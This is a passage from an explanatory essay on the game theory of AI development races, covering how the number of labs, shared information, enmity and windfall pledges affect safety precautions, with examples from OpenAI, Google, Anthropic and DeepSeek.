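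The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm that achieves AGI can expect to benefit. With more firms, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that this happens because a firm that stays out suffers from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

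For example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 20 to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 30%, building AGI has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −30. If it enters, it has an even chance of being first and expects −23. Both firms therefore enter, although both would get 0 if neither did. In this example, building AGI stops being worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe passes one in six, and the critical number of firms is the number at which the risk passes that point.

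A worse catastrophe wouldn't discourage the firms in this example from entering. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, entering would still be better than staying out by 7, because the loss is the same whether a firm enters or stays out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a related result from a different model, about when competitors deploy a dangerous technology. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which they deploy early at an expected loss, and finds that greater catastrophic risk enlarges this region.

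Fudenberg and Koh found the opposite, that enough danger rules out racing at full speed. The effect of danger depends largely on whether holding back makes a catastrophe less likely. Restraint achieves nothing if a rival will build the same dangerous system on the same day regardless. But a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason for restraint if one firm's slower pace lowers the total danger or gives the rival a reason to slow down too.

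The critical number also matters for policy, because it determines whether extra resources for each firm make AGI safer or more dangerous. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that it may be best to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress. The researchers also see a case for adding a publicly funded team that puts safety before speed, because it could lead private firms to be more cautious.

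### When each lab brings its own computers

A new AI company usually brings money and computers with it instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan gives every lab its own computing power. Each lab spends 5% of it on safety research and divides the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. The labs race through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

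Delay gives safety knowledge time to accumulate, so a lab will wait another month if this lowers the danger enough. With more rivals, it requires a larger reduction, because arriving early can win it the prize from more competitors and because, in the main version, each lab's AI accounts for only 1/*n* of the industry's danger. The next table shows the required reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the total danger over the takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of 100% corresponds to a 63% probability of catastrophe.

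| Labs | Reduction in hazard required to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a fifth lab changes nothing, because four labs already spend everything they can on capability. The direction in which the probabilities change is more informative than their values, which are not forecasts. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the competition for the prize so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability.

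Even the direction of the effect is less certain if each lab's AI is equally dangerous regardless of how many other labs exist. Rushing then harms a lab as much in a large field as in a small one. In Gan's formula for this case, the reduction a lab requires is about 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Labs therefore spend less on capability once there are more than three of them.

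The turning point comes at

1 + √(1 + prize/stake),

where the stake is what a surviving lab is worth without the prize. Gan assumes that the prize is three times the stake, which puts the peak at three labs. If it were eight times the stake, the peak would be at four. The formula has the same form as the one for the worst number of teams in Polborn's model, because in both cases a lab's carelessness harms it equally however many rivals it has.

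The models still give different results for the total risk. Gan finds that this risk rises with each added lab, from one to five, even where individual labs slow down, because each adds a dangerous AI of its own. In Polborn's model, AIs of equal power are either all safe or all catastrophic, so another AI adds no danger by itself. Which assumption is better depends on what goes wrong. If all the labs use a training method with the same hidden flaw, an extra lab adds little risk. If the danger is that someone steals a model or mishandles a test, every extra lab is another place where this can happen.

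### How many teams there have been

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, OpenAI's closest rivals were Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Anthropic was less than two years old and had not released a chatbot. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that it led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The index combines the results of many tests into one score. No model since has led it for much more than three months.

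Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times by the summer of 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. This counts changes between models, so a company could replace its own model at the top. The next table shows some of the record-setting models listed by Epoch AI.

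| Model | Developer | Date | Score | 90% interval | Margin over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 |

Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, so the last two margins each represent about two months of progress. The intervals of neighbouring models overlap in both cases, so the new leader may not have been better.

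Narrow margins can mean either that the race is very close, which is dangerous in the 2013 model under public information, or that coming first no longer matters much. DeLong takes the second view in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, arguing that if the best model's edge over the pack has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market is no longer winner-take-all. The percentages mean little, because the index has no natural zero. Even a tiny lead could be decisive if the next system were powerful enough to prevent others from catching up.

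New companies kept arriving, including Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek, which all started in 2023. Others left or fell behind. Inflection, an American start-up, stopped competing at the frontier in March 2024 after Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many users in 2025, and the company built a new laboratory to catch up.

The next table gives two rough counts of competing teams. The narrow count includes companies at or very near the front. The broad count includes the developers that the Future of Life Institute graded, so it also depends on how many the institute chose to examine.

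| Year | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 or 3 (OpenAI and Google, with one or two laboratories) | – |
| 2023 | 1 (OpenAI, for most of the year) | – |
| 2024 | At least 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 6 |
| 2025 | At least 2 (OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | 8 |
| 2026 | 3 (in the AI Futures Project's scenario) | 9 |

Both counts are higher in 2026 than at their lowest, but the rise in the narrow one is small.

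OpenAI's cuts to its testing times fit the 2013 model's prediction. GPT-4 had no close rival. By the time the Financial Times reported the cuts in April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken first place. But OpenAI's shrinking lead, rather than the number of teams, could have caused the cuts. When information is public, extra teams raise the risk only by narrowing the gap between the best two, so one strong rival could have had the same effect as five.

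The size of the prize also complicates the comparison. In an all-pay contest, a larger prize attracts more teams and gives each team a stronger reason to hurry. If investors came to expect a larger prize after ChatGPT's release, the number of teams and their haste would both have increased, even if neither caused the other. AI models also became more capable, which gave companies more to sell and more dangers to test for.

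The best evidence would come from the arrival or departure of a single competitor. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. His statement links a new competitor to faster releases, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cut any tests. DeepSeek was also unusual in offering a strong model very cheaply, so an additional ordinary rival might not have the same effect.

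### Merging teams

Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to change the number of teams. Under public information, though, the effect depends on which teams merge. The next table uses the earlier example of three teams with capabilities of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1 and an enmity of 0.5. In that example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6.

| Merger | Leader's advantage | Disaster risk |
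|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 40% |
| The two strongest, with a joint capability of 1.5 | 0.4 | 20% |
| The two weakest, with a joint capability of 1.2 | 0.3 | 40% |
| The two weakest, with a joint capability of 1.4 | 0.1 | 80% |

Merging the leading teams makes the race safer. Merging the followers has no effect if the new team is only as capable as its stronger member, but it makes the race much more dangerous if pooling their staff and computers brings the new team close to the leader.

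Google combined Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, while trying to catch up with OpenAI, and said the merger would speed up its progress. This merger resembles the last row more than the second, although the two laboratories already had the same owner. A merger of leaders came up that November, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Reuters reported that the board had approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about running OpenAI and merging the two companies, and that he had declined.

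OpenAI had already promised something similar in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

In the example with three teams, this promise would help everyone. If the second team stepped aside, the leader would face only the weakest team and could raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.8. A team gives something up by keeping the promise only if it might have won. The second team would lose the race either way, but its expected payoff would rise from 0.3 to 0.4 because the leader would be more likely to succeed.

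Real developers have always had a chance of winning. When the lead changes every few weeks, no project is clearly ahead, so the clause is hardest to apply in a close race, where it would do the most good. The clause also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival shares its values and is careful enough. OpenAI has continued to compete with all the other leading developers and has not announced that any of them meets the conditions.

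The main objection to having fewer teams is that it concentrates power. With no competitor to offer an alternative, a single developer of the most capable AI could charge what it liked, ignore criticism and perhaps dominate governments. The 2013 model leaves this out. Competition law is also an obstacle to mergers. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Agreements on safety and pace might bring some of the benefits of a merger while keeping the companies separate.

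The objection that merging projects concentrates power is weaker if the race is winner-take-all, because a race among five competitors would also leave one dominant winner, and that winner would be less careful than a merged project. A merged project might even spread power more widely if several companies or governments shared control of it. If several developers can prosper side by side, keeping them separate does protect against concentrated power. But coming first is then worth less, so the companies have less reason to cut precautions and there is less need to merge them.

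## What the teams know about one another

A leader can respond to a close rival only if it knows the rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues call it surprising that disaster tends to become more likely when teams know one another's capabilities, or even just their own.

### Why knowledge can add danger

In the earlier example with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, a team that learns its capability is only 0.5 cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.25. It now expects to lose three times out of four, so its own carelessness will rarely harm it. Even a team that learns its capability is 1.9 lowers its safety level slightly, to 0.95.

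The earlier formulas show that this holds in general. The strongest possible team, with a capability of *µ*, chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en* − *e* + 1) if it knows its capability and *µ*/(*en*) if it doesn't, up to a maximum of 1. Because *e* is never above 1, knowing its capability never makes this team more careful, and weaker teams that know theirs choose even lower levels.

Learning about a rival can work in either direction, since it makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer.

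### Capability, progress, precautions and methods

The 2013 result concerns only capability, which is fixed for each team from the start. Companies may also learn about their rivals' progress, precautions and methods, and each of these affects a race differently.

News about progress can calm a race or speed it up. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into an atomic bomb, later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But such news may come too late to matter. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, the Manhattan Project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

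In the 2013 model, teams can work out one another's precautions because they all know the rules and calculate the same equilibrium. Real companies can't do this, so one that wrongly believes its rivals are careless may lower its own standards unnecessarily. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals and Anthropic's promises about "highly capable" models both depend on knowing how careful other companies are, so neither can work well without some disclosure.

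Sharing a method changes the capabilities themselves. In the earlier example with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the second team copies enough of the leader's methods to close half the gap, the lead falls to 0.15 and the leader's safety level to 0.3, so the risk rises from 40% to 70%. If a university publishes a discovery that helps both teams equally, the lead and the risk stay the same.

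### When luck can decide the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax this assumption. Two states compete, and each has a score *k* equal to its capability minus its safety level, as before. State 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

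where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, the winner is random. As *m* grows, a small lead counts for more, and the result approaches the 2013 model.

Two equally capable states that know they are level show what luck changes. If one lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4. Each extra win is worth *es* to it, so the gain is *emsε*/4. It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins become more dangerous by *ε*, so the cost is *ε*/2. Gain and cost are equal at

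*s* = 2/(*em*), or 1 if *em* ≤ 2.

The next table uses an enmity of 0.5.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a score lead of 0.1 | Safety level of two level states | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.2 | 80% |
| Infinite (the 2013 model) | 100% | 0 | 100% |

With enough luck in the race, two level teams that would take no precautions in the 2013 model take full care.

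Adding luck also singles out one of the 2013 model's equilibria under public information. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, for any finite *m* above 0, their version has only one equilibrium in which neither state randomises its choice. As *m* grows, the leader's safety level in that equilibrium approaches the value given by the published 2013 formula. The peculiar equilibrium described earlier, in which the second team takes no precautions, therefore disappears once a laggard has any chance of winning.

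When capabilities are revealed in this model, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut their precautions steeply. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare private and public information at an enmity of 0.9 and a *µ* of 1.44. The 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% in both cases at those values, so any difference between the two comes from luck. Public information is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous from there up to 20, where their plot ends. At an *m* of 6, a score lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

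This depends on which teams cause the danger. When luck matters more, teams that are behind win more often, which adds to the danger because they tend to be the least careful, but teams also gain less by cutting safety. Under public information, most of the danger comes from close races. A tiny cut in safety that would have decided such a race barely affects it once luck matters more, so both teams quickly become more careful. Under private information, the danger comes from weak teams that don't know how far behind they are, and these teams raise their safety levels more slowly.

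A race in which states don't know even their own capability is no riskier, at any level of decisiveness, than one in which each knows only its own. That part of the original claim holds, but the broader claim that risk keeps rising as teams learn more does not. Whether learning a rival's capability is also harmful depends on how much luck there is, as well as on enmity and *µ*.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, since a state that loses may still run dangerous tests. This makes the race more dangerous in all three information conditions. When the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, enmity is 1, and no state knows any state's capability, including its own, states that were taking less than full care halve their safety levels. They do so because each state's precautions slow it down as much as before, but it now controls only half of the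 overall safety.

### Four races from the Cold War

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with one historical case for each combination of information and gap.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: low risk | The race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| **Public information** | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | States that stayed out of the nuclear race under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

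The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had given its own satellite programme little priority, hurried to launch a satellite within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons, so its rivals didn't know they were behind and did not start a race.

The missile gap is weaker evidence than it seems for the benefits of sharing information. American officials believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this belief drove a risky build-up that shared information might have prevented. But the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000, so at least 95% of the build-up came after it knew of the mistake. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how carefully a state develops them.

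### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, one of the three researchers who developed the 2013 model, asks what happens if AI developers publish their algorithms, code and scientific ideas as they go. He expects the final stage of the race to become closer, because developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in their data and computing power.

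A close race can keep a leader from pausing or accepting worse performance when it might need to. If the leader paused for six months to design, build and test controls for a working AI, at least one of the many rivals just behind would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. And if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it without falling behind, even as a stopgap.

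Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. Outsiders can find mistakes that a project's own staff miss, and this helps safety more than capability, because people fool themselves more easily about whether an AI is safe than about what it can do. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the gains for itself, and a rival that expects to share in those gains has less reason to rush.

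He therefore judges each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques is good as long as it doesn't reveal much else. Openness about goals and governance is generally good too, because it builds trust. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Openness about science and code most directly narrows the gap between competitors.

Methods developed many years before the finish will have spread by then even if they aren't published, so a project loses little by being open early. It could start open and close later, but others could not then rely on its early openness as a promise to share.

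OpenAI followed roughly this path. When Bostrom wrote, openness was part of the new organisation's brand. In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data, hardware and training method from its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety.

### What developers know now

Developers know much more about their own models than they did in 2013, when Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were close to complete ignorance. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves with the computing power and data used to train it. OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. A company that can make such predictions knows a good deal about its next model before paying to train it.

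Developers also know a lot about one another's released models. Anyone can buy access to a competitor's model and test it within hours. Public benchmarks compare models on the same problems, and leaderboards rank them. Many developers also publish system cards, which describe results on tests for dangerous abilities.

These sources are imperfect because companies know that others are watching. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on a popular leaderboard based on users' votes, but Meta released a different version to the public. Outsiders can also learn more from system cards about what a model can do than about how much time and effort went into making it safe.

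Developers test new models internally before announcing them, and outsiders can only guess how far these models are ahead of the public ones. A company may therefore know its lead over its rivals' released models but misjudge its lead over the models they are about to release.

Scaling laws reveal less about the capability that matters in the 2013 model, which is the ability to build the decisive AI. They predict average performance better than the appearance of a particular skill, and nobody knows which skills would be decisive. The leader on Epoch AI's index has also changed so often that first place this month is a poor guide to who will be first in three years. Developers are therefore still partly ignorant of this capability, and ignorance is the safest condition in the model.

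The present race therefore most resembles the public-information case for released models and the private-information case for unreleased ones. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, such knowledge is most dangerous when the race is close and decisive. The AI race is clearly close, but its decisiveness is harder to judge. They suggest looking at how confident developers are about the path ahead, since scientists in the atomic bomb race became more secretive and hurried more once they knew that a bomb would work. By that measure, scaling laws have made the AI race more decisive. But if small leads keep vanishing within weeks, they can't yet give much advantage, which suggests that the race is less decisive.

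### The "code red" of December 2025

The best-documented reaction to a rival's result is OpenAI's response to Gemini 3, which came three years after Google's own "code red" over ChatGPT. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 with strong results in mathematics, coding and reasoning about images. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports, citing The Information, that about two weeks later Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that he was declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (Bloomberg, 2025) adds that he asked staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents. A week later, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a Fortune conference that the company was trying to improve its models faster and would soon release a series of new things (Fortune, 2025).

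The memo links a competitor's success to a decision to speed up, and such evidence is usually missing. But it doesn't show that OpenAI took less care. According to the reports, OpenAI postponed work on advertising and agents. They don't mention safety tests. Agents can act without supervision, so delaying them may have reduced some risks.

OpenAI was also probably not reacting to what it had learned about Google's capability. In the same memo, Altman wrote that the model OpenAI would release the following week had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. If he believed this, he declared an emergency while thinking that OpenAI was ahead in capability. He may have been more worried about competition for users. Goldman reports that Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users, against 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and that OpenAI needed to raise another $100 billion. A company in an ordinary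 market would respond to such figures the same way.

Google's experience in 2022 fits the model somewhat better. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that Google's own chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT appeared, and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later. Google already knew its own capability and its product's faults, but ChatGPT gave it new information about a rival. It then planned faster reviews and released Bard, as described earlier. But ChatGPT's popularity was as much evidence of demand as of OpenAI's ability.

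### Staff moves, copied answers and open weights

Some of a laboratory's methods get out even if it stops publishing. Bostrom noted in 2017 that ideas travel with staff and interns. By December 2025, according to Goldman, dozens of leading OpenAI researchers had left for Meta's new laboratory or for Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Researchers who move bring knowledge of what worked and what failed, which can save a rival months of experiments. They can also bring safety methods.

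Another route is distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*.

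In September 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger campaign, attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Two days earlier, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI had accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their development and claimed that it had significantly shortened their development times.

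These accusations call for some caution. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has consistently supported export restrictions against China, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) points out. The agencies' advisory says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and R1 came out in January 2025. China rejects the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). American companies may also copy Chinese models, since the same article cites a report that Thinking Machines used answers from a Moonshot model to generate early training data.

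If the accusations are broadly right, distillation matters in the race models because it narrows the lead. It doesn't give the copier the original model's code, weights or training data, and a company that only copies released models can't get ahead. But in the 2013 race model, when information is public, a rival makes the race more dangerous just by coming close. Anthropic adds that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which would be dangerous even if the copier never won.

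Publishing a model's weights spreads capability more completely than distillation does, because rivals get the model itself. They can find out exactly what it can do, though they can't learn from the files alone how its developer trained it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their flagship models secret.

Leaders can defend their lead by revealing less, but this can also make it harder for outside researchers to study their models. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder to copy but also prevents outside researchers from checking it for signs of deception. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. If a company mistook a safety researcher for a copier, the researcher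 would be testing a model that behaves differently from the real one.

### Who should learn what

In the 2013 model, the race is safer when teams don't know their own capability, but a responsible developer has to measure what its AI system can do to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic both tie their safeguards to such measurements. The teams in the 2013 model don't need these tests because they already know the danger.

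Ignorance of rivals is easier to achieve, but it has drawbacks that the model leaves out. A company that can't see how careful its rivals are may assume they are careless. Hidden capabilities also make restraint harder, because a team can't tell whether the others are holding back too.

Developers can reduce the conflict by treating each kind of information separately. They can publish safety techniques and evidence of their precautions while keeping training methods secret. They can also give sensitive results to a regulator or an independent tester instead of publishing them. The tester could then confirm that two close rivals are both careful without telling either how close the race is. This works only if the tester is competent and keeps the results confidential, and if the developers can't show it a different model from the one they use.

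Disclosing capability can prevent a race when rivals are far apart, but it would do harm when they are close and the race is decisive. For rivals that are far apart, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest agreements to identify weak laggards and share technology or money with them so that they don't race.

A policy of hiding a close race would probably fail if each company decided for itself whether to publish its results. A company that is far ahead has good reason to publish, since its results may discourage others from racing. If only such companies publish, rivals will take silence as a sign that a lead is small. The companies would therefore need a common rule about what to publish, and they would have to adopt it before they know who is ahead.

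## Enmity between teams

How strongly a team reacts to a close rival depends partly on how much it would mind losing. The 2013 model measures this with enmity, *e*, the share of the value at stake that a team loses when another team succeeds safely.

A team with an enmity of 0.3 is indifferent between a rival's certain, safe success and a gamble with a 70% chance of its own success and a 30% chance of disaster. Enmity is thus the greatest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win rather than let a perfectly safe rival win.

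### Dislike, prizes and distrust

Enmity in this sense depends on how each team expects to fare if the other wins, not on whether their chief executives like each other. It can be low if each expects to benefit from the other's AI, and high if the winner takes the whole market.

A large prize doesn't always mean high enmity either. Suppose winning is worth *V* to a team, a rival's safe success is worth *L*, and a disaster costs it *D*. Then

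*e* = (*V* − *L*) / (*V* + *D*).

If *V* is 10, *L* is 4 and *D* is 10, enmity is 0.3. If *V* rises to 20 and nothing else changes, enmity rises to 0.53. But if the loser's payoff, *L*, also rises by 10, to 14, enmity falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

Distrust of a rival's precautions can start a race even between teams with no enmity. If enmity is set to 0 in the opening two-team example, each team would be just as happy to see the other succeed. But suppose each wrongly believes that the other's safety methods don't work, and that any AI the other builds has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If both teams take full care, team A has an even chance of winning and expects a payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If A cuts its safety level to 0.8 and B doesn't, A is certain to win and expects 0.80. If B cuts too, A still does better by cutting (0.65 against 0.50). Both teams therefore cut, each to stop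 a rival it considers unsafe from building the AI, and the real risk of disaster rises from zero to 20%.

In this example, A values B's victory at 0.5, just as it would if it trusted B completely and had an enmity of 0.5. Outsiders who see only A's haste can't tell whether distrust or enmity is the reason, but the remedies differ. Because A already wants B to succeed, a share of B's profits would not change its behavior, but proof that B's precautions work would end the race. If A instead trusted B and had high enmity, a share of the profits could help and proof would not.

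### Why risk falls with enmity

Lower enmity makes cutting corners less attractive, whatever the teams know about one another. A team gains less from overtaking a rival when enmity is low, but cutting corners still adds the same danger in races the team would have won anyway. The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to five teams with *µ* = 1.

| Enmity | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
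|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 58% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 22% |

Turning bitter enemies into ordinary competitors lowers the risk less here than turning competitors into near-partners. Under no information, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, and halving it again to 0.25 lowers it by another 40. Under private information, the risk stays above 17% however small enmity becomes. The remaining risk comes from weak teams' distrust of even weaker teams, which is justified in this case.

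Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Their formulas for no information and private information still hold at these values, and the risk keeps rising. Under public information, the risk stops rising at 1, because the second team is by then willing to drop all its precautions to win.

Very high enmity would also give teams a motive for sabotage, which the model does not include. At an enmity of 1.5, a rival's safe success is worth −0.5, so a team that was sure to lose would benefit from undermining the winner's precautions.

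### A promise to share the winnings

Bova and colleagues extend the 2013 model to ask whether a windfall clause would make the race safer. Under such a clause, developers promise to give part of any extreme profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly.

They add two variables. The pledge, *τ*, is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, written *d* here, measures how a firm feels about the donations. It is 0 if the firm values money given away as much as money kept, and 1 if giving the money away is as bad as a disaster. Winning safely is then worth 1 − *τd*, and the firms behave as if their enmity were

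*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*).

The donations go to the same causes whoever wins, so the pledged part of the prize gives nobody a reason to hurry. The next table uses the main example of Bova and colleagues, with two firms, an enmity of 0.5, *µ* = 2 and public information during the race. The firms sign the pledge before they know their capabilities.

| Donation enmity | Pledge | Effective enmity | Disaster risk | Expected payoff of each firm |
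|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.36 | 17% | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.40 |

If the firms like the causes fairly well, they gain more from the added safety than they lose in profits, and the strongest pledge is best for them. If they dislike the causes, the clause still makes the race safer, but they would be worse off and wouldn't sign. Firms would sign a full pledge up to a donation enmity of about 0.42. With five firms, the limit rises to 0.67 because the race without a clause is so dangerous. Firms would then sign even if they would rather let a rival win and keep its profits than give their own away.

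Firms can also sign the pledge once they know who is ahead. In the earlier example with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 without a pledge. With a donation enmity of 0.2, a pledge of 45% is enough for the leader to take full care. Its expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.91, and the second team's rises from 0.30 to 0.64. However, a leader that is far enough ahead to take full care anyway has no reason to sign, since it would give money away for no extra safety.

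The clause has weaknesses even where all the firms would benefit from it. In the version that Bova and colleagues study, it takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one refusal blocks it. They also concede that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. They argue that firms would seldom want to leave the clause during the race, but this doesn't show that the winner would pay afterwards.

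OpenAI once made a similar promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025, long before any investor could have reached it. The cap gave competitors little reason to relax because it bound only OpenAI, and its removal shows how easily a company can withdraw such a promise before it costs anything.

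Shared ownership can lower enmity without a pledge. Court filings made public in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic. If Google cared only about money and would otherwise get nothing from Anthropic's success, this stake would lower its enmity towards Anthropic by 14%.

### Fear of DeepMind and distrust of OpenAI

The windfall clause assumes a prize that can be divided. The founders of OpenAI worried about who would control AI itself, and control is harder to divide. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that year with several others. In early 2016 Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news, because of what he saw as its philosophy of having one mind rule the world.

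The founders later feared one another for the same reason. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his worry about DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, creating a dictatorship with AGI. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to give Musk a structure that would let him become a dictator himself. In early 2018 Musk proposed taking control of OpenAI through a majority stake or by merging it into his car company, Tesla, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The others refused, and he left the board that year.

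These emails became public through OpenAI's own releases and as exhibits in Musk's later lawsuit. Both sides chose what to highlight, but the emails were written years before the suit, so they are better evidence than what the same people said in court. They show enmity as the 2013 model defines it, because the writers worried about what a rival would do with a working AI. They don't show that this fear made OpenAI less careful. The messages about competing with Google mostly concern money and control.

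Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic the next year. In a 2024 interview, Dario Amodei denied they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and said they had their own idea of how to build AI carefully. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy, and that working for insincere ones only contributes to something bad. This is closer to distrust than to enmity, although someone who considers a rival's leaders dishonest may also fear what they would do with a safe AI. Amodei gave both accounts years later, when he was running a competitor, and both make his company look good.

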